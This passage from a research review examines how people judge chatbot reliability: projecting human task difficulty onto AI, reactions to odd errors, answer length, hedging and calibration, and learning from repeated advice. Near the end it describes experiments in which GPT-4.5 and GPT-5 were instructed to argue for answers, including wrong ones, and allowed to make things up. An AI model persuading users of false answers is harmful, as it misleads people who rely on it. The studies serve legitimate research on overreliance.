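This pattern depends on how the gap between strong and weak changes with difficulty. On easy questions, the strong chatbot succeeds 1.4 times as often as the weak one, and on hard questions 6 times as often. For failures it is the other way round: the weak one fails 6 times as often on easy questions but only 2.25 times as often on hard ones. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio property, and the models that exam boards use to score pupils normally have it. (The inequality for failures in the paper points the wrong way, apparently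 by mistake, since it contradicts the paper's own prediction.)

But suppose how hard people find a question doesn't affect the chatbots' accuracy. The strong chatbot then gets 77.5% right on both kinds of question and the weak one gets 40%, the averages of their earlier scores. In that case, it shouldn't matter which kind of question the user saw.

| What the user sees | Chance it is strong, if human difficulty matters | Chance it is strong, if it doesn't |
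|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy question | 58% | 66% |
| Passes a hard question | 86% | 66% |
| Fails an easy question | 14% | 27% |
| Fails a hard question | 31% | 27% |

A user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot finds hard what people find hard will do the arithmetic correctly but get the figures in the middle column instead of the correct ones in the right-hand column. Even before she has seen any answers, she expects the chatbot to get 82.5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones right, when the true figure for both is about 59%.

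Real users may only partly project human difficulty onto the AI. In the model, the difficulty a user assigns to a question is a weighted average of its difficulty for people, with weight λ, and its difficulty for the AI, with weight 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that the user has a vague sense of what is hard for the AI and fills the gap with what is hard for people. The vaguer that sense is, the larger λ becomes.

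### Predicting a person and predicting ChatGPT

For the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schoolchildren to adults online and to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in August 2023. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. GPT-3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults, and failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

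They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other. Participants attempted ten problems themselves and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. They earned small bonuses for accuracy.

For every 10-point increase in difficulty, people lowered their predictions by about 6.6 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and a 65% chance on the hardest, which was too low. Their average prediction of 80% was close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but the predictions barely helped identify which problems it would miss. They explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance, compared with 39% of the variation in people's.

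The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought machines were good at maths, since a very able person would also do well on hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux checked the second explanation by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the other person. These participants' predictions for that person fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same drop as in the predictions for ChatGPT. So participants may have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

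Participants were probably more aware of difficulty than someone chatting at home would be, because they had to attempt each problem first. The experiment shows that people use difficulty to judge an AI when they have just felt it themselves, and the effect could be weaker when they haven't.

The second half of the experiment tested how people revise their predictions. Participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on one of the hardest problems, saw how it had done on a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and then predicted again. The estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on a hard problem lowered them about 5 points less than a failure on an easy one.

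Similarity could also explain the result for successes, because people were always predicting performance on a hard problem, which was more similar to another hard problem than to an easy one. It can't explain the result for failures, because it would make failing a hard problem lower people's predictions more than failing an easy one. The failures are therefore better evidence for the ability model, even though the effect was smaller. However, Anthis and colleagues' experiment with diagrams found no significant difference of this kind.

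### Delegating to Morgan or to a black box

One answer is little evidence, and a user might stop projecting after seeing dozens. But Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on using an AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. Suppose such a person gives an AI only the hard tasks and sees it do better than people. Under the ability model, they conclude that it has more ability than people and must also be better at the easy tasks, so they hand those over too. If it does worse than people on the hard tasks, they stop using it and then see nothing that could change their mind.

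The second experiment set up a case where using the AI for every problem is a mistake. For each of 60 maths problems, 30 easy and 30 hard, participants chose either a random person or an AI to answer it, then saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind.

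Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo whose sample answers appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The others worked with an AI that the instructions called a black box and described without suggesting a person. The researchers expected the black box to discourage projection.

In the final choice, 34% of the people who had worked with Morgan gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box (p = 0.016). The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

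These percentages come from 117 people, so the difference in over-adoption amounts to about 11 participants. An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted less with the black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which problems people found hard. For the second sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school", and participants then made the best choice more often with the black box. The evidence that a plainer presentation reduces over-adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

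Over-adoption was also a mild mistake here. Someone who used the AI only for the hard problems could expect 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for someone who used it for everything and 10.1 for someone who gave everything to people.

It is less certain that projection caused the difference, because the black box also lowered people's expectations in general. Before the 60 rounds, people thought Morgan would solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box 75%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 71% and 61%, each five points from the true figure of 66%. A person who simply trusts an AI less will also give it fewer easy problems, which happened to be the right choice in this experiment.

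Dreyfuss and Raux have two answers to the objection that the black box only lowers trust. First, the difference in over-adoption was about as large after they adjusted for people's starting expectations. Second, people in the earlier sample who thought Morgan was good at easy problems tended to think it was good at hard ones, but by the end there was no significant link for the black box. This would fit with the black box making people less inclined to think in terms of a single ability, but the two links did not differ significantly (p is about 0.09 on the published figures). A stronger test would use an AI that beats people at the easy problems and loses at the hard ones. If the black box only lowers trust, people should wrongly decline to give it the easy problems.

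The result also doesn't show that every humanlike presentation makes people rely on an AI more. Chen and colleagues' companion video, for example, had no detectable effect on reliance.

### Mistakes no sensible person would make

People project onto an AI their own sense of which answers are similar, as well as which tasks are difficult. If a parent asks someone which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one and a recommendation for a brand of baby food both fail to answer the question. The parent can see how the first misunderstanding arose, but the baby food reply would make them wonder whether the other person was listening.

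Dreyfuss and Raux took these examples from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares the user's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the best-matching answer, which staff have already checked, rather than writing a new one. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. It measures similarity differently from a person, so a match that looks absurd to a parent can score well.

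The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same thing and received useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful each answer was. Another estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question the way Dewey had. This produced five pairs in which both answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other.

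In the main experiment, 905 people read three good conversations followed by two failures. All the participants had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Half saw the more reasonable failures, and the other half saw the less reasonable ones. They all then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles.

Unreasonable failures reduced trust by 75% more than reasonable ones did, and reduced people's estimates of how often Dewey was right by 80% more. Of the people who had seen unreasonable failures, 39% chose the link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) asked Dewey a question. Because these counts are small, the difference in link choice is the firmer result.

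One kind of failed answer may have been slightly more useful than the other. About 26 parents rated each answer, too few to detect a small difference. In a pair about a baby with COVID, the average usefulness scores were 1.76 and 2 out of 5. A parent shopping for a car seat may also get some use from advice on installing it. The researchers adjusted for rated usefulness, but that adjustment depends on how accurate the ratings were.

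It is harder to settle whether participants were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so a bizarre mistake is weaker evidence of its overall quality than it would be of a person's. But participants didn't know how Dewey worked and had seen only five answers, and an absurd match is some evidence that a matching system is poor. To show that they overreacted, researchers would need to compare how often good and bad chatbots make absurd mistakes, using several chatbots of known quality.

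Unreasonable mistakes may become rarer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared people's wrong answers on a set of visual puzzles with those of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Stronger models' errors were harder for a computer to distinguish from human errors than weaker models' errors were. If the same is true of conversation, users of stronger models will see fewer mistakes that look absurd.

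### How closely human and machine difficulty match

How misleading it is to project human difficulty onto AI depends on what is hard for current models, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In most of the studies from 2025 and 2026, questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, but the link was loose and varied by subject.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people and eight models chose which of two explanations better fitted the beginning and end of a short story. Items that more people got right also tended to be the ones more models got right (correlation 0.67). For maths, *RIDE* (2025) reports that models' average accuracy tended to fall as human ratings of difficulty rose (correlation −0.52).

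If difficulty for people and difficulty for the models both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 means that, of two questions drawn at random, the one people find harder is also harder for the models about 73% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 67%, and with 0.3 it is 60%. With no correlation it would be 50%.

Averaging over many models evens out their individual quirks, so these figures could overstate how well projection works for a user, who normally talks to one model. But the link also held for a single model in Arthur's data. People got 82.5% of the items right that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of those it got wrong, a correlation of 0.53. The equivalent correlation for GPT-3.5 on the school maths problems is below 0.1. However, some of the agreement in Arthur's test may reflect faulty questions. When both people and models do no better than chance at choosing between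 two explanations, the official answer may be doubtful.

The link between what people and models find hard is weaker elsewhere. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, to estimate how hard students would find medical licensing, English reading and SAT questions. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty measured on real students, and the models' own pattern of right and wrong answers matched it even less. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) also reports low correlations on school tests. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on deliberately confusing code and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models, but no significant link for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions.

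The link between human difficulty and model accuracy can also be weak because a model has become good enough to get nearly every question in a subject right. GPT-4 got about 95% of Dreyfuss and Raux's 414 problems right, so people who gave it a 65% chance on the hardest ones would have been much too pessimistic. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Accuracy generally rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on cause and effect. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better than people but matched the pattern of people's answers less closely than some weaker models did.

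Human difficulty is more useful for predicting whether a model will succeed when a task is near the limit of the model's abilities. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave AI agents long office jobs on a computer, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that should take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that should take more than 163 minutes. Newer models may well manage longer jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents succeed less often on programming tasks that take people longer, though time predicted success imperfectly.

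But models can fail at tasks that people find easy. According to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in puzzles where people found them easily. Kelly and colleagues' test was made up of tasks that were easy for people but hard for models, though the best models now solve most of them on a single try.

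### Which questions, or which chatbot

If the tenant assumes that a chatbot finds hard what people find hard, she may predict poorly which questions it will get wrong but still judge fairly well whether it is a good chatbot overall.

Dreyfuss and Raux's data illustrate this. They also gave the 414 problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to the trends they fitted, GPT-4 failed about 2% of the easiest problems and Bard about 26%. On problems that 80% of people get wrong, GPT-4 failed roughly 10% and Bard roughly 50%. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to be talking to either. If it fails one of the easiest problems, the chance that it is GPT-4 drops to about 7%. If it fails one of the hard ones, the chance drops only to about 17%. These numbers are rough because the published slopes are rounded, but easy failures do seem to be better evidence of which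 chatbot she has, as the ability model predicts.

Bard's accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as the 3.2 points by which participants lowered their predictions for ChatGPT. If they had been predicting Bard's accuracy instead, they would have been right about the effect of difficulty, but still too optimistic about its overall score.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias, because human performance is a natural starting point for someone who knows little about an AI. A user who ignored difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the errors of projection but would need to see many more answers. Projection is worth using when human and machine difficulty are closely linked.

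### Too much trust and too little

The same habit can make a user trust a chatbot too much or too little, depending on which answer she happens to see. In the example where human difficulty makes no difference to the machine, a user who sees it get a hard question right gives it a 91% chance of getting the next easy one right, when she should say 65%. If she sees it fail an easy question, she gives it a 17% chance of getting the next hard one right, when she should say 50%. So a tenant who has watched a chatbot explain a difficult clause in her lease may not check whether it copied the date correctly, but if she sees it get the date wrong first, she may never ask about the clause.

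Psychologists earlier reported two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to use it. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain why researchers find both.

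Their maths experiment contains a version of both appreciation and aversion. Before seeing any answers, people gave ChatGPT an average 80% chance of answering correctly and another person 64%, which looks like appreciation but was justified, since ChatGPT was better. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their predictions more than seeing it fail a hard one, so some aversion may come from researchers showing people mistakes that look easy to avoid.

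But projection can't be the whole explanation. It implies that people judge a machine's mistake as they would a person's. If they forgive a person but not a machine for the same mistake, they must also believe something different about machines, perhaps that a machine that fails once will fail the same way every time. Projection doesn't explain people's high initial expectations either, because in the ability model these reflect a belief that the machine is capable.

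Dreyfuss and Raux did not test their suggestion on the older experiments. One could test it by repeating an aversion experiment with mistakes on tasks of varying difficulty, made by a machine for some participants and by a person for others. If projection causes the aversion, participants should abandon the machine much more often after mistakes on easy tasks than after mistakes on hard ones, and those who see a person make the mistakes should show the same pattern.

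## Judging an answer by its wording and length

People who have never tested a chatbot can't learn from its earlier mistakes, but they can notice that an answer sounds sure or is long. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones using these cues. They also compared people's confidence with the model's own, which chatbots normally don't display.

### The model's own confidence

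When an LLM is about to answer a question with options A to D, each letter has some probability of being its next token. Steyvers and colleagues took these four probabilities, rescaled them to add up to 1, and treated the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, they add up to 0.80, so the model's confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

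For questions without answer options, the researchers had the model give a short answer, then showed it the question and answer together and asked whether the answer was true or false. They calculated its confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

### People's confidence compared with the model's

The first experiment used three models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o mini (labeled GPT-4o in the paper) answered 336 trivia questions, usually in a word or two. The 122 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

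The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone gives 20 answers a 60% chance of being right and another 20 a 90% chance. If 50% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the differences are 10 and 30 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.20.

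| Model | Participants | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 39 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than guessing, while people did only slightly better than guessing. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

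The calibration gap was large only for the multiple-choice questions, where people were much too confident. Part of their overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included many questions that the model was unsure of. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been correct about the model's usual performance but 22 points too confident in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain the result for PaLM 2, though, which got about half of the questions right in both the full set and the selection. It also doesn't explain the low AUCs, which don't depend on average confidence.

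The explanations may also have been harder to judge than those of a current chatbot. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave each model the answer it had chosen and asked it to explain that answer, so the explanation supported the answer whether it was right or wrong. A model that works through a problem before answering might express more uncertainty.

### Longer and more technical answers

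In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version left out the explanation and gave only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

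People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor for the first difference is 25, meaning the data are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. For the second difference, it is over 100. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data are about four times as likely if there is no real difference as if there is one.

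This experiment shows that a longer answer can raise a reader's confidence even when length is unrelated to accuracy. That extra confidence would be reasonable if chatbots' longer answers were right more often, but the experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers set the length themselves.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that a newer model, GPT-5, gave to reasoning questions. The researchers had changed seven of the answers so that their conclusions were wrong. Participants rejected wrong answers of medium length 54% of the time, but short ones only 25% and long ones 31%. Because the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, each percentage depends on only a few questions, and the medium-length errors may simply have been easier to spot. A firmer result is that participants judged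 right answers correctly 71% to 81% of the time, far more often than wrong ones, even though the reasoning above each wrong conclusion still supported the right one.

In nine experiments with 6,698 people, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found that jargon could make explanations more satisfying while making them harder to understand. Readers assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. A satisfied reader doesn't necessarily think the explanation is true, but a tenant who reads that her deposit is subject to "statutory forfeiture provisions" may well assume there is a legal argument behind the phrase.

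### How people judge each other's knowledge

People also use wording to judge one another, with some success. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer trivia questions on subjects such as basketball and famous authors, and describe pictures related to each subject. Another 160 people read two people's descriptions of the same pictures and chose which of the two had probably scored higher on the trivia.

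Evaluators were right 65% of the time when they saw one description from each person, and 74% when they saw twelve. These are good results, because even someone who knew both people's scores on half the questions could predict who did better on the other half only 79% of the time.

Specific details were a useful clue to how much someone knew. People who got over 90% of the trivia right included about three times as many details in each description as people who got less than half right. There was no clear evidence that they used more words overall.

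But details can be false, as when one participant described a picture of Stephen King as "the writer of Jurassic Park", which Michael Crichton wrote. Bower and colleagues conclude that less knowledgeable evaluators counted specific statements whether they were true or false, while more knowledgeable ones discounted the false ones. Their estimates suggest a smaller contrast. In their statistical model of evaluators' choices, each true detail added 0.32 to a person's score. Each false detail added 0.14 if the evaluator got half of the trivia right, and about zero if the evaluator got 90% right, so even the less knowledgeable evaluators gave false details less than half the credit of true ones. The model assumed that any penalty for false details grows with the evaluator's knowledge. The researchers compared it with a model that had no penalty, but not with one in which the penalty is the same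 for everyone.

Detail is a good clue to what a person knows, because someone who barely recognizes Stephen King usually has little to add. Only 14% of the specific statements in the experiment were false. An LLM can add a statute number and two exceptions to a wrong deadline as easily as to a right one, so relying on detail could mislead the tenant. Neither experiment tests this directly. The 65% also doesn't show that people judge each other's knowledge better than they judge an LLM's, since comparing two descriptions of one picture is probably easier than rating answers to unrelated questions.

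### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people pay attention to how sure an answer sounds, developers could use its wording to convey the model's confidence. Verbal uncertainty is wording that shows how sure a system is, and a hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt.

People do respond to such words. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, confidence was clearly lower after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and lower after that than after "I am sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 100% for "I know it's". (The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.)

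Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the ratings where the phrase fit the confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "I am somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

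| Model | Calibration error, ordinary explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matching closed about one to two thirds of the discrimination gap. With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error fell below the model's.

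These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, so about half of the improvement remained. Also, no participant used a chatbot whose hedges consistently reflected its accuracy, and people might respond more strongly to hedges they have found to be reliable.

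Asking the models to sound unsure could also change the content of their explanations. One short GPT-3.5 explanation began with doubt that the answer was A and ended by stating that it was D. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the researchers instead had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone. Matching gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the improvement doesn't depend on one way of producing the hedges.

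However, matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could now sense which answers were doubtful, but unlike the tenant, who can look up the statute, they had no way to find a better one.

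### When a hedge helps

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Some participants had no AI. The others saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing from July 2023, chosen so that four were right and four wrong. One group saw no hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong.

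Overall, people who saw first-person hedges gave the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges were right 68% of the time, which was not significantly higher than with no hedges. People with no AI did about as well as the first-person group, at 74%, but the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than most people would experience today.

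One objection to hedges is that they make people abandon good answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
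| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

The objection is partly correct, since hedges did lead people to miss some right answers. But they prevented more wrong ones, probably because people could check. In the first-person group, 34% of participants' answers drew on their own internet search when the AI had hedged, compared with 23% when it hadn't. Checking may reveal a mistake, and if the answer is right, checking will usually confirm it and take only some time.

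Whether hedging helps therefore depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. If *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong, the hedge helps on average when 8.4*e* > 3.0(1 − *e*), or when *e* is above about 26%. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, because the estimates are imprecise and missing an error may do more harm than rejecting a right answer.

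In this experiment the error rate *e* was 50%, so even random hedges helped. With a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, random hedges would do harm. If it hedged all 100 of its answers in the first person, people would avoid 0.8 errors among the 10 wrong answers and lose 2.7 of the 90 right ones. If it hedged only 15 answers, including seven of the wrong ones, people would avoid about 0.6 errors and lose about 0.2 right answers. So hedges have to vary with the chance of error to work. The gain in this example is small, but people may react more to hedges they seldom see.

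Hedging can also preserve good answers that a chatbot would withhold if it declined to answer when unsure, and the user can then check them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%.

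The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for right answers that a listener accepts and penalizes it for wrong answers the listener accepts or right answers the listener rejects. A model that hedged on everything would do badly under this method.

The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is weak. People who saw first-person hedges and people who saw impersonal ones did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI. Within the groups, the impersonal hedge significantly reduced agreement with the answer it introduced, from 85% to 71%. The first-person hedge reduced it from 80% to 73%, which was not significant. The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.36.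 A company might avoid the hedges for that reason even if they help users.

### Whether newer models hedge in the right places

The method Steyvers and colleagues used to measure confidence may work less well on newer models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) explains that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over everything it writes before answering. By the time the model produces the letter A, its reasoning may already have reached A, so the probability of that letter can be high even if the reasoning was shaky.

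Users can also ask a model how sure it is, but the reliability of its answer varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used an unusual task, guessing an author's age, and found that for five of six models, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether an answer was right. Average confidence differed so much between models that a high figure was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

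Ordinary users see confidence expressed in phrases such as "I think" more often than in percentages. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges consistently. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and measured each model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. They then averaged the internal confidence behind each phrase.

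A phrase's meaning shifted from one kind of question to another. Someone who learned what each of GPT-5's phrases meant from one set of questions would misjudge its internal confidence by 11 points on average for similar questions, but by 26 for a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across subjects. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, and for most models it fell sharply when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones. A tenant can therefore learn more from whether the chatbot hedges than from whether it writes "probably" or "I believe".

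Liu and Cohan compared hedges with internal confidence, not with accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong deadline every time would count as confident, so even a perfectly faithful hedge would not warn the tenant. Yona and colleagues accept this limit. They want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and they call the remaining errors "honest mistakes". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Eikema and colleagues in which fine-tuning, a further round of training, made models' hedges match their uncertainty more closely.

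Developers can also mark uncertainty visually, but more detailed marking isn't always better. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Marking the uncertainty of the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

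### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can mean different things to readers of different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer translated MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase showing how sure they were. In English, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time when it used strong wording, compared with 19% overall. In the other languages, it was wrong 15% to 18% of the time when it used strong wording. The larger Llama model was wrong 36% of the time in English when it used strong wording and 33% overall, so its strong wording was no sign of accuracy.

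Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them difficult geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, which Rathi and colleagues see as a risk.

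Japanese readers may have good reason to discount hedges. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones, although it got 77% of the questions right in Japanese and 81% in English. Even if every wrong Japanese answer had been hedged, about three in five of the hedged answers would have been right.

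## Learning from repeated advice, with and without the correct answers

A tenant who uses the same chatbot for months gets many chances to judge it, but she may seldom find out which answers were right. If she writes to her landlord on the thirty-first day and he pays, she still won't know whether the legal deadline was thirty days or forty-five, because he may just have wanted to avoid an argument. Ground-truth feedback means being told the correct answer after deciding whether to accept advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on an AI assistant changes over several conversations, with and without this feedback.

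### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say whether it reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9. The researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and in the first two experiments participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

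Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. In each conversation, it was instructed to defend a particular answer and allowed to make things up.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all four ("helpful"), in two ("mixed") or in none ("unhelpful"). In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its answer.

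- **Experiment 1.** 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question they had been very unsure of, with an average confidence of 21%.
- **Experiment 2.** 128 students did the same without seeing the correct answers.
- **Experiment 3.** The researchers randomly decided which of 420 students got feedback. About half of the students had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always defended a wrong answer.
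- **Experiment 4.** 263 American adults got advice from either the AI or another participant, always with feedback.

### What feedback changed

| Experiment | Feedback | People | Switched to a helpful adviser's answer | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
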